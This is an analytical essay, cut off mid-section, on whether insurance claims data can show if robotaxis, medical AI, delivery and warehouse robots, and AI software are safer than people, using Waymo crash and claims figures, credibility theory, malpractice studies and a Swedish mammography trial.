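Suppose an insurer charges 8 cents a mile, of which 5 cents pay for claims, and then cuts the price of automated miles to 4 cents. It may expect claims on those miles to cost only 2.5 cents, or it may expect them to cost 4 cents and accept a loss after expenses to win customers. Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) described Lemonade as trying to capitalize on interest in the technology, so marketing may partly explain the discount. A discount that lasted through several years of claims on many cars would be better evidence than one at launch.

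Repair costs can change premiums without any change in safety. In HLDI's Mazda data, the median collision claim rose from $1,767 in 2014 to $4,750 in 2024. Insurers would have had to raise prices substantially even if Mazda owners had not crashed more often.

Safety equipment can reduce the number of claims while raising the average cost of a claim. In *How crash avoidance tech simultaneously raises and slashes repair costs* (2026), HLDI's Matt Moore compares 2017–22 cars with and without a bundle of assistance features. The equipped cars had almost 40% fewer property-damage claims, but the average claim cost about 15% more. Moore attributes the increase to the features preventing mostly cheap, low-speed collisions, which leaves a larger share of costly ones. Expensive sensors can't explain it, because property-damage cover pays to repair the other car. Total property-damage costs were almost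 30% lower, so a premium based on cost would understate the reduction in the number of claims.

Legal uncertainty also raises premiums. If it is unclear whether a court would hold the owner or the manufacturer liable, an insurer may charge more even for a car that seldom crashes.

### The data that insurers lack

Lemonade priced automated miles separately because Tesla gave it the data to identify them. Most insurers don't have such data. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) says insurers still need credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before they can charge differently for automated miles.

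Insurers may not know which cars have the technology. HLDI needed lists from BMW and Mazda to identify them, and an owner can add or update software long after buying the car. In *Insuring Autonomy* (2026), a July presentation to state legislators, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) asked for a way to identify the systems and software on each vehicle, and for consistent names for them. It also wants owners to control their vehicles' data and be able to share it with insurers. It wants a car's records to show which system was on during a crash, and insurers to be able to get the data and video afterward on reasonable terms.

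Ownership of those data is partly unsettled. The federal Driver Privacy Act of 2015 gives a car's owner or lessee ownership of the data in its event data recorder, which stores details such as speed and braking before a crash. Odom sees that law as a possible model for newer systems, whose cameras and sensors collect far more. Odom also asks who would supply such data to adjusters, and at what cost.

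The AV Safety Data Act, proposed in Congress, would help with part of this. The *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2026), sent to a Senate committee in February, supported the bill. It would write the existing federal crash-reporting rules into law and make companies report the miles they drive on public roads, a figure that NHTSA has declined to require. Companies would also have to report unplanned stops and interference with emergency services.

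NAMIC was more wary of a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act. The draft would limit states' power to keep automated vehicles off their roads if the manufacturer had prepared a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. NAMIC feared that the wording could override state rules on registration and insurance. The bill's sponsor said the draft was not meant to interfere with state laws on matters such as traffic and licensing.

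IIHS has also called the current federal system inadequate for tracking a large expansion of automated vehicles, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026). Mandatory mileage reports would let outsiders calculate crash rates for every driverless fleet, including those that now publish nothing. They would be less useful to a company insuring a privately owned Tesla, which would still need to know how many of the car's miles the software drove and whether the software was on when the car crashed to price the policy.

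## Does a claims record predict new cities and new software?

Waymo's published claims record comes from four cities, but by November 2026 the company was operating in 15 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Denver, San Diego and Tampa had opened to the public only in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In August, Waymo had also opened a new type of vehicle, the Ojai van, to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). *Creating an all-weather Driver* (Waymo, 2025) describes extending the company's system to snow, which is almost absent from its driving record so far.

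### One update changes every car

Motor insurers can price next year's policies from last year's claims because the mix of drivers they cover changes slowly. But a robotaxi software release, like a chatbot update, can change the whole fleet's behavior at once.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because a shared fault could let them drive past ramp closures and into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The problem returned, with 11 more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9. Waymo then issued another recall, which apparently covered its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None of the 11 incidents involved a collision, so liability claims would not have revealed the problem.

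Waymo pools all its software releases when comparing its crash rate with human drivers'. It says that splitting the miles by release would leave too little data for each, and that it tests every release separately before launch. But a pooled crash rate changes slowly after a bad release. If a new release tripled the rate of injury crashes over 10 million miles, there would be about 20 such crashes instead of seven, but Waymo's overall reduction relative to human drivers would fall only from 82% to 81%.

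### Credibility theory

Actuaries have long had to set prices for groups with too few claims of their own. Credibility theory is their method for deciding how far to trust a group's own record and how far to rely on the wider average. A standard version, the Bühlmann–Straub formula of 1970, is:

Z = w ÷ (w + K)

Estimated rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × overall rate

- Z is the credibility weight, from 0 to 1, that the group's own record gets.
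- w is the group's exposure, here the millions of miles driven in one city.
- K is the typical variance of results within a group, for one unit of exposure, divided by the variance of the true rates between groups.

K is larger when results within each city vary more, and smaller when the cities' true rates differ more. A larger K gives more weight to the overall average and less to each city's own record.

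Doyeon Jang applied this to Waymo in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. The study uses 648 crashes that Waymo reported under the Standing General Order (SGO) between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles in four cities. The reports name three software versions, but about 99% of the crashes have the same label.

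Phoenix had 134 crashes over an estimated 46.6 million miles, or 2.90 per million, compared with 5.59 for the four cities together. Jang's figures imply that K is about 55.9 million miles, so Z = 46.6 ÷ (46.6 + 55.9) = 0.455. The estimate for Phoenix is then:

0.455 × 2.90 + 0.545 × 5.59 = 4.37 crashes per million miles

With the same K, a city's own record would need about 500 million miles to get 90% of the weight. The Insurance Institute's study had only 0.6 million miles for Austin, so Austin's record would get about 1%.

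### Problems with the mileage

The last column of this table replaces Jang's division of the miles between cities with a more recent one.

| City | SGO crashes | Jang's miles | Crashes per million miles | Z | Credibility estimate | Crashes per million miles, with 2026 mileage shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 million | 6.98 | 0.394 | 6.14 | 7.0 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 million | 2.90 | 0.455 | 4.37 | 4.5 |
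| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 million | 7.23 | 0.315 | 6.11 | 5.0 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 million | 10.15 | 0.115 | 6.12 | 5.7 |

Jang divided the 116 million miles among the cities in proportion to the driverless miles Waymo had driven in each by the end of 2025. This gives too many recent miles to Phoenix, where the service is oldest, and too few to cities where it has grown quickly. Waymo's totals for June 2026 imply that Phoenix had about 26% of the four cities' new miles in the first half of the year, not the 40% Jang's method gives, and that Austin had 11%, not 6%.

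With those newer shares, the highest city rate is about 1.5 times the lowest, instead of 3.5 times. The right shares for Jang's period, which began in mid-2025, probably lie between the two sets. Much of the apparent difference between cities may therefore come from the mileage estimates. Waymo's injury-crash rates, which use its actual mileage in each city, are also fairly similar across cities.

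K is doubtful too. If crash rates within a city varied only by chance, K would be under 1 million miles with Jang's city rates and about 5 million with the revised ones. Phoenix's own record would then get more than 80% of the weight. Jang's K is much larger because it comes from differences between software versions and quarters within each city, which were far greater than chance would produce. Some of those differences may be real, but Waymo doesn't publish mileage by version. A wrong guess about how far a rare version drove would make its crash rate look very unusual.

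### Borrowing evidence from similar cities

The Bühlmann–Straub formula gives a city with no recorded miles the overall average, whatever its streets are like. Jang tried to improve on this by giving more weight to cities that resemble the new one.

Jang divided seven cities into 5,239 hexagons, each about 460 meters across, and collected public data on the roads, junctions, traffic lights, population, commuting habits, land use and fatal crashes in each. A small neural network then learned to give similar codes to hexagons where human drivers crash at similar rates. Averaging the codes of a city's hexagons gives a code for the whole city, and comparing two cities' codes gives a similarity score of up to 1. Boston and San Francisco score 0.87, and Phoenix and Austin score 0.91.

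Suppose Waymo's cars crash more often in San Francisco than its roads and weather would lead the model to expect. The forecast for Boston then rises as well, because the two cities are so similar. Jang produced forecasts for three cities in which Waymo had no usable record:

| City | Most similar Waymo city | Forecast crashes per million miles (median) | 95% interval | Median × 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
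| Miami | San Francisco | 0.68 | 0.045 to 11.345 | 4.2 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 1.18 | 0.143 to 8.276 | 7.2 |
| Denver | Austin | 0.98 | 0.203 to 3.935 | 6.0 |

The top of the Miami interval is about 250 times the bottom. An insurer could not set a useful price from that range alone.

Denver has the narrowest interval, which is hard to justify. Its forecast is based mainly on Austin and Phoenix, where snow is rare, and the model's weather factors cover rain and fog but not snow. Jang acknowledges that the similarity score may also miss hazards specific to driverless cars, such as construction zones and emergency vehicles.

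### Why the forecasts are too low

All three medians are far below 2.90 crashes per million miles, the lowest rate in any of the four cities. This is strange because the method builds its forecasts from those cities.

The likely cause is a missing term. Leaving aside a small adjustment for how each version performs in each city, Jang's model of the crash rate is:

Crash rate = baseline × effect of roads and conditions × city effect × software-version effect

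But the forecasting formula in the paper's appendix contains only the first three terms. The estimated effect of the dominant software version is 1.81 on a logarithmic scale, which multiplies the forecast by e^1.81, or about 6.1. Restoring the software term raises the medians to between 4.2 and 7.2 (the table's last column), well within the range of observed city rates. An insurer that used the published Miami median would expect about a sixth as many crashes as the full model predicts.

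The intervals need recalculating rather than multiplying by six, because errors in the baseline and the version effect partly cancel out. The same crashes could fit a high baseline and a small version effect, or a low baseline and a large one.

The dominant version accounts for about 99% of crashes, but if it also drove 99% of the miles, its crash rate would be the same as that of the other versions. The factor of six therefore doesn't show that the dominant version is six times as dangerous as the others.

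The omission also distorts Jang's example of updating a forecast after the first million miles in a new city. Jang treats three crashes as a bad start, but at the four cities' average rate, a fleet would have five or six over that distance.

### Did the similarity score help?

Jang tested the method by leaving out one city at a time and predicting its crashes from the other three. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual number of crashes, so a score closer to zero is better. Using one crash rate for every city scored −133.2. Letting the rate differ between cities, without a measure of similarity, scored −28.2. Adding the learned similarity measure did not improve the result, scoring −30.2.

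The single rate scored badly mainly because of Phoenix, which accounted for −86.9 of its total. Jang probably overestimated the miles driven there. A rough calculation with the 2026 mileage shares gives the single rate a total of about −35, close to the more complex models' scores. This suggests that Waymo's average crash rate is a reasonable first guess for a new city, but the evidence comes from only four cities, all with little snow.

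Jang then used simulations to estimate how many cities it would take to show that the learned score predicts better than a simpler measure of similarity. With 40 crashes in each city, about twelve cities would give an 80% chance of detecting the advantage. The simulations assume that the learned score is correct, so they can't show that it is, and detecting the advantage in real cities might take more data.

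Waymo now operates in more than twelve cities, but it publishes mileage for only five areas. At the average SGO crash rate, Waymo would need to drive about 7 million miles in a city to record 40 crashes. A test based on 40 liability claims would need about 92 million miles per city, because the 2024 claims study found only 0.43 claims per million miles, counting both property damage and bodily injury. By June 2026, only Phoenix had reached that distance.

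The rate of SGO crashes is about 13 times the rate of liability claims. Dividing Jang's crash forecasts by 13 wouldn't give reliable claim forecasts, because the share of crashes that lead to claims may be different in a new city.

### How long should old miles count?

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strictest view, that tests can support a claim about software's reliability only if they used the same version of the software. It expresses doubt that data from earlier versions can help when the software relies on machine learning, because engineers can't explain well enough how the new model differs from the old one. Under this rule, a company that updated its software every few weeks would never build up a useful claims record.

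Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for a way to make partial use of old evidence in a new context. In their example, a car has driven without failures in winter and must now drive in summer. An assessor is 80% sure that the chance of failure in any one driving situation is at most 1 in 10,000 in each season, and 90% sure that summer is no riskier than winter. After 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84% confident that the summer failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000.

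Adding 1,000 winter situations without a failure raises that confidence to about 90%, the same gain as from roughly 120 more summer ones. Each old winter situation is therefore worth about an eighth of a new summer one in this example, and further winter driving adds less and less. The ratio depends on the assessor's starting beliefs, so it doesn't apply in general. The example also keeps the software fixed, and the researchers leave software updates to future work.

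For updates, an evaluator needs claims and miles for each release, and a threshold for review set before the release goes out. At Waymo's present pace, a release that ran on the whole fleet would drive 25 million miles in six or seven weeks. These thresholds assume the claim rates from the 2024 study and Jang's overall crash rate:

| Event | Expected over 25 million miles | Review at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a doubled rate |
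|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property-damage claims | 9 | 17 | 1% | 62% |
| Bodily-injury claims | 2 | 6 | 2% | 21% |
| SGO crashes | 140 | 168 | 1% | Nearly 100% |

Injury claims are too rare to reliably show whether their rate has doubled, and many would arrive after the next software release had replaced the current one. Crash reports are a better early warning, even though they include crashes for which Waymo wasn't responsible. Incidents without a collision, such as driving into a closed lane, need their own threshold, which might be a single event.

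A gradual rollout would make the comparison more reliable. If Waymo put a new release on a random half of its cars in each city, the other half would face the same traffic and weather in the same weeks. A difference in crash rates would then be much easier to attribute to the software.

The evaluator should also state in advance how quickly old evidence loses weight. One simple rule is to halve the weight of earlier miles and claims at each major release. Three releases that each drove 25 million miles would then count as 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 = 43.75 million miles instead of 75 million. One-half is arbitrary, so the evaluator should also publish the results with old miles at full weight and at zero weight. If the fleet looks safer than human drivers only when the old miles count in full, there is not yet enough evidence that the current software is safer.

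## Which other AI deployments have a comparable human claims record?

Comparing an AI system's claims with people's works only if claims follow harm in about the same way for both. For any activity:

Claims per unit of activity = (harms per unit × share of harms that lead to a claim) + claims made without such a harm

Suppose a machine injures half as many people as the workers it replaces. If 30% of injuries lead to a claim in both cases, and nobody makes unfounded claims, the machine's claim rate is also half the human rate. If only 15% of the injuries it causes lead to a claim, its claim rate is a quarter of the human rate, and it looks twice as safe as it is. The share of injuries that lead to claims seems to differ even for cars, since Waymo's injury crashes led to claims about a quarter as often as human drivers' did. The difference can be much larger in other fields.

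### Six conditions for a fair comparison

Both groups need a countable unit of exposure, such as miles. Without one, nobody can tell a more dangerous system from a more widely used one. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count of AI incidents reflects how readily people report them, how much people use the system, and how often it does harm per use. If reports about a tool double while its use triples, harm per use may have fallen by a third. The paper classes vehicle crash filings as direct measurement. It recommends giving no estimate where the plausible range for a harm or its exposure spans more than a factor of 100.

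For a human claims record to be a fair benchmark, nearly everyone who does the task should carry insurance. Otherwise the insured people may be unusually careful, and their low claim rate will make AI look worse by comparison. If insurers exclude AI from their policies, the injuries it causes will no longer appear in their claims records, and AI will look safer than it is.

For a claims comparison to work, harm has to become visible soon after it happens. A driver notices a dented door at once, but a patient whose doctor misreads a scan may learn of the tumour two years later, and may never learn that the scan showed it. If AI software misread the scan, the developer may have replaced it by the time the patient files a claim.

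The injured person also has to know whom to claim from. If a doctor, a hospital and a software company all contributed to a decision, one injury can lead to three claims with three different insurers, or to no claim at all if the patient can't prove whose mistake it was.

Frequent small losses make it possible to compare AI and human claims records quickly, as property-damage claims did for Waymo. If an activity produces only rare and very expensive claims, the comparison takes longer, as it does with road deaths.

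Finally, people must do the same task as the AI under the same liability rules, or the share of harms that lead to a claim will differ for legal reasons. Driving only partly meets this condition, because someone hurt by a driverless car may sue over the car's design as well as its driving.

### Most negligent injuries in hospitals never lead to a claim

Medicine also has a human claims record, but the claims are only very loosely related to how much harm patients suffer. Doctors carry malpractice insurance, which pays patients harmed by careless treatment, and their insurers have decades of records.

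The best-known evidence comes from the Harvard Medical Practice Study. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) took 31,429 randomly chosen people who had been in New York hospitals during 1984, and checked malpractice claims from across the state to see which of them had filed one. Reviewers had used the patients' medical records to judge which of them their care had injured and which of those injuries were due to negligence. Of the 280 patients judged to have negligent injuries, eight had filed a claim. The share was 1.53% when weighted to represent the whole state, with a 95% interval from zero to 3.2%.

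The researchers estimated that there were 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims across the state, a ratio of 7.6 to 1. Far fewer than one in eight negligent injuries led to a claim, however, because most of the claims came from patients who, in the reviewers' judgment, had no negligent injury. The Doctors Company's *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate*, a critique by a malpractice insurer, adds that the reviewers found no medical injury in 26 of the 51 claims, and malpractice in only nine.

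On these figures, a hospital could become much safer with little change in its claim rate. Per 100,000 admissions, there were about 1,000 negligent injuries and 130 claims, about 15 for those injuries and about 115 others. If an AI system halved the negligent injuries and changed nothing else, 500 fewer people would be hurt, but total claims would fall by only 6%, to about 122. Detecting that fall with 80% probability would take about 1.7 million admissions with the AI, even if the human claim rate were known perfectly.

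The New York records are more than 40 years old, and patients today may be more or less willing to claim. But later research also found a loose connection between claims and errors. For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert, Mello and colleagues had doctors review 1,452 closed claims from five insurers. The doctors found no error in 37% of the claims and no injury in 3%.

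Insurers sorted these claims fairly well. They paid 73% of those that involved an error and 28% of those that involved an injury but no error. Counting only paid claims, as the Waymo and Swiss Re studies apparently did, would raise the share that involved an error from 61% to about 81%. But it would also discard 236 of the 889 claims that involved an error. Injuries for which nobody filed a claim would be missing however the claims were filtered.

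The reviewers also disagreed most about the kind of error that AI diagnostic tools are meant to prevent. When a second doctor reviewed a sample of the files, agreement on whether there had been an error was 0.80 for surgery but only 0.42 for missed or delayed diagnosis, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If experts with the full file often disagree about whether there was a diagnostic error, the number of diagnosis claims is a poor measure of how many errors occurred.

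Malpractice claims are also slow and large. On average, patients took two years to file and insurers took another three to close the claim. At that pace, the typical claim over a scan misread in December 2026 would close at the end of 2031. Four-fifths of the claims involved a significant or major disability or a death, and the average payment was about $485,000. Medicine has no equivalent of a dented bumper, which is a common, inexpensive loss that people report within days.

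### What unit would the human benchmark use?

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organization, says most claims end without a finding against the doctor, according to Claims Journal's *AMA Research on Claims Shows ‘Broken’ Medical Liability System* (2026). In the first of two reports behind that article, the AMA (2026) used surveys from 2016 to 2024 to estimate how often doctors face claims. It also cites a study of 6,779 closed claims from emergency departments and urgent care, in which 65.9% were dropped, dismissed or withdrawn.

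Claims per doctor can mislead in the same way as claims per insured car. Suppose a radiologist reads 10,000 scans a year, and AI support raises that to 15,000. If the chance of a claim per scan stays the same, claims per radiologist rise by 50%, and the AI appears to have made radiology more dangerous. A fair comparison would use claims per scan, grouped by the type of scan and how ill the patients were. Hospitals have that data, but malpractice insurers would have to link it to their claims.

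### Malpractice claims that involve AI

Claims involving AI tools rose 14% between 2022 and 2024, mostly in radiology, oncology and cardiology, according to Risk & Insurance's *Malpractice in the Digital Age* (2025). The trade magazine attributes the figure to internal insurer data but doesn't give the number of claims, so the rise could be from seven claims to eight. It also doesn't give the number of times doctors used the tools. Claims per use would have fallen by 43% if use doubled over those two years, but risen by about 9% if use grew by only 5%.

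The largest shared database of malpractice claims is Candello, a data collaborative run by the insurer CRICO, which has records of about a third of all American malpractice claims. Its newsletter on AI (Candello, 2025) counts more than 12,000 diagnosis cases that closed between 2015 and 2024, with losses of about $4 billion, or roughly $330,000 each. The newsletter presents them as cases that AI might help to prevent, but doesn't report how many involved a doctor's use of AI, so the figures don't provide a claims record for AI.

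Canada has unusually complete coverage because a single body, the Canadian Medical Protective Association, defends about 95% of the country's practising doctors. *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* (Mostafapour, Fortier and colleagues, 2026) searched the association's advice files from March 2023 to February 2025 and found that 46 of the 12,135 cases in which doctors had asked for advice were about AI. Most of these concerned paperwork, especially AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes. Doctors asked, for example, whether they needed the patient's consent or who owned the data. Because these were requests for advice rather than claims, they show what worried doctors but provide almost no evidence of how often AI hurt patients.

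Court records offer even less evidence. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 cases and found 51 decisions about physical injuries from software of any kind, some of them outside medicine. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Systems for Healthcare*, collected 12 American legal cases and 19 other reported harms from 2021 to 2024, in a list not meant to be complete. They focus mainly on health insurers' use of algorithms to refuse payment for treatment. A patient harmed that way would sue the insurer, so the case would not appear in a doctor's malpractice record.

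Changes in malpractice cover could make future claim counts harder to interpret. An insurer that excludes AI could report very few AI claims simply because it had stopped paying them. Risk & Insurance reports that many malpractice insurers are adding AI exclusions or requiring special training before they will cover AI. Others sell extra cover for practices that rely heavily on AI, while The Doctors Company had no AI exclusion as of October 2025, according to Medical Economics (2025).

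### AI changes the liability of the doctors who use it

In most medical uses, AI advises a doctor who makes the decision, so a claim reflects the work of both. The same is true when a driver supervises partial automation. The AI's advice can also become evidence against the doctor, which further complicates medical claims.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments with mock juries. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient. In a second case, about a missed lung cancer, 78.7% did. Both percentages were higher than when the AI had also missed the problem. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist if they learned how often the AI was wrong.

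Real juries hear more evidence than that, and most claims never reach one. But if lawyers and insurers expect juries to react this way, AI could reduce mistakes without reducing claims. Suppose radiologists miss 100 bleeds per million scans, and 10% of those misses lead to a paid claim. With AI support they miss only 70, but 15% of those lead to a paid claim because the AI had flagged many of them. Paid claims rise from 10 to 10.5 per million scans, even though radiologists miss 30 fewer bleeds.

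The effect may also vary between countries. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites American experiments in which jurors were more likely to blame doctors who rejected an AI's recommendation. It then investigates whether the same happens where court-appointed experts determine liability.

In November 2026, the AMA called for legislation to shield doctors from liability when AI products harm patients, and it wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. Such a law would reduce claims against doctors as soon as it took effect, even if just as many patients were hurt.

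Contracts already help determine who is liable in some cases. Mello and Guha describe a lawsuit over a heart-screening program that classified a young adult with a family history of heart defects as normal. The patient died weeks later. The court let the case against the doctors go to trial but dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because its licence left the final decision to doctors. Under a different licence, the same software error might have counted against a different company.

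### The Swedish mammography trial

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by measuring patients' health directly. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read it, and helped them spot suspicious areas.

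The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These cases might lead to claims over missed breast cancers.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
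| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not show that AI reduced these cancers. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading was at most 20% worse, and the result met that standard. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant.

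Together, the sensitivity figures and interval cancer rates imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it. AI screening therefore found 76 more cancers, but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Apart from that, the gap implies that most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years, either because AI helped to find them very early or because they would never have caused trouble. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, which makes it somewhat less likely that the extra cancers would never have caused trouble.

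Claims could not have answered the question, because each group would have produced only one or two claims if interval cancers led to them as rarely as negligent injuries did in New York. Many interval cancers also involve no negligence, since some are invisible on the earlier mammogram. The trial counted every interval cancer it could identify, whether or not the woman blamed anyone, and random assignment meant that the two groups of women differed only by chance.

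The trial also included an early safety check. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. This showed that detection had not dropped, well before anyone could count the interval cancers.

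The trial tested radiologists working with one AI system in one country's screening programme, so its results may not apply to hospitals that use different software, or to the same software after a major update. Hospitals would still need to monitor outcomes after adopting the system.

### Delivery robots and drones

Harm from machines that move around in public is usually easier to see than harm in medicine. The main difficulty in assessing these machines is finding the right human benchmark.

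A pavement delivery robot might trip a pedestrian or scratch a parked car. The victim usually notices at once, and the robot probably has its operator's name on it. But a courier on foot seldom needs liability insurance and rarely hurts anyone, so there are few human claims to compare with the robot's. If the robot replaces a courier in a car, motor claims can provide a benchmark, as long as claims are counted per delivery rather than per mile, because a mile driven by a car is too different from a mile travelled by a robot.

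If each delivery by car takes three miles, a million deliveries would lead to about nine property-damage claims and three injury claims at the human claim rates from the 2024 Waymo study. A robot fleet that made 1.2 million deliveries without an injury claim would then be significantly below the human benchmark. To allow this comparison, an operator would have to publish its claims and deliveries and state how much of each loss it pays before its insurer gets involved.

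Drones are harder to judge from liability claims. If one crashes in an empty field, the operator bears any loss of the drone and its parcel. A third-party claim arises only if the drone injures someone or damages someone else's property, so a fleet could crash often and have almost no claims until a drone hit a person. Crashes per flight hour would reveal the danger sooner. The human benchmark is also unclear, because a van driver delivers the same parcels but poses different risks, and a remote pilot already depends on software to keep the drone steady.

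### Warehouse robots and workers' compensation

Most American employers must carry workers' compensation insurance, which pays for injuries at work regardless of fault. These claims therefore avoid one of the main weaknesses of motor liability claims, which depend on fault. If a warehouse robot crushes a worker's foot, the insurer pays even if the worker stepped into its path. Injuries are also common enough to count, many claims are small, and employers know how many hours their staff work.

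Warehouse injury claims don't allow a direct comparison between a robot and a human doing the same job. Robots don't file injury claims, so replacing people with them is enough to remove some claims. Analysts would have to compare whole warehouses with and without robots, and the result could depend on the unit they choose. For example, a hypothetical warehouse has 1,000 workers and handles 10 million parcels a year, with 60 injury claims. After robots arrive, it handles the same number of parcels with 600 workers and 42 claims. The remaining jobs are more dangerous, with claims per 100 workers up from 6 to 7, but fewer people are injured overall, and claims per million parcels have fallen from 6 to 4.2.

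Robots can also cause injuries without touching anyone. If they bring shelves to workers faster than before, more workers may strain a shoulder from constant lifting. The claim will record the strained shoulder but probably not that a robot set the pace, so counting only claims that mention a robot would miss these injuries.

### Surgical robots

Surgical robots have a good unit of exposure, the operation, and surgeons still perform many of the same operations without them. But in ordinary use a surgeon controls the robot's arms, so the claims record measures the surgeon and the machine together. Surgeons may also choose the robot for healthier patients or simpler cases, which would make it look safer than it is.

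When something fails, it is hard to trace who or what was responsible. Mello and Guha found that patients who sue over faulty software in medical devices often lose because courts require them to identify a specific design flaw, not just show that the software failed. They also describe an infusion pump that gave a patient a lethal dose of morphine after someone reprogrammed it incorrectly. A claim that mentions a device is therefore not always evidence against the device.

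American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their medical devices, including surgical robots, to the Food and Drug Administration. Like robotaxi crash reports, these reports lack the exposure data needed to calculate rates, which for surgery is the number of operations. Rates of complications, repeat operations and deaths per operation would be a better measure, preferably from a trial that randomly assigned patients to robotic or conventional surgery.

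### How the deployments compare

The scores in this table are judgments about how people use and insure each technology. For robots and drones in particular, they do not come from claims data.

| Deployment | Countable exposure | Near-universal insurance | Visible, prompt harm | Identifiable responsible party | Frequent small losses | Humans doing the same task under the same rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
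| Driverless taxis (reference) | Yes (miles) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly (design claims are also possible) |
| AI that helps to read scans | Yes (scans) | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Surgical robots | Yes (operations) | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Pavement delivery robots | Yes (deliveries) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Delivery drones | Yes (deliveries or flight hours) | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
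| Warehouse robots | Yes (hours worked or parcels) | Yes | Partly | Yes (employer pays) | Yes | No |

Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because some failures are much easier to fix than others. Malpractice insurers could record whether a doctor used AI, which product and version, and whether the doctor followed its advice. In Canada, one organization could do this for nearly every doctor. But these records would not help anyone find a missed tumour sooner or lead more injured patients to claim, so judging the safety of scan-reading AI will still require trials and health records.

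Randomizing the rollout of robots is a more promising way to make up for the missing benchmark in warehouses. A company that plans to install robots at 40 sites over two years could choose at random which 20 get them first. For the first year, the other 20 would be a comparison group without robots, with the same employer and the same kind of insurance. The company could then compare the two groups on all injury claims, from strained shoulders to crushed feet, per hour worked and per parcel.

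## Can claims reveal the risks of chatbots and AI agents?

Insurers now sell cover for mistakes by AI software, but none appears to have published its claims along with a measure of how much customers used the software. Waymo and Swiss Re calculated a claim rate for robotaxis, but without these data nobody can do the same for chatbots or for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or changing computer code.

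### Performance guarantees

The German reinsurer Munich Re launched aiSure, the first insurance for AI, at the end of 2018. *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022) reports that few customers bought it at first. aiSure covers the cost if AI software falls short of the performance its seller guaranteed to customers. Munich Re says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it examines how the developer built the model and bases the premium on the model's quality and stability. It also offers liability cover for generative AI, including for false statements and copyright infringement.

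In February 2026, the insurer Mosaic began selling a version with up to 15 million euros or dollars of cover, according to *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026). It pays when a system misses an agreed accuracy target (*Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, The Royal Gazette).

Munich Re says this kind of insurance suits frequent, inexpensive losses. Losses of that type made it possible to compare robotaxis with human drivers so quickly. But claims on a guarantee mainly measure how well the seller predicted its software's performance. Suppose one company guarantees that its software will read 99% of invoices correctly, and it reads 98.5%. Another guarantees 95% and achieves 96%. Only the first company has a claim, although the second company's software makes mistakes more than twice as often.

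### Liability cover for AI

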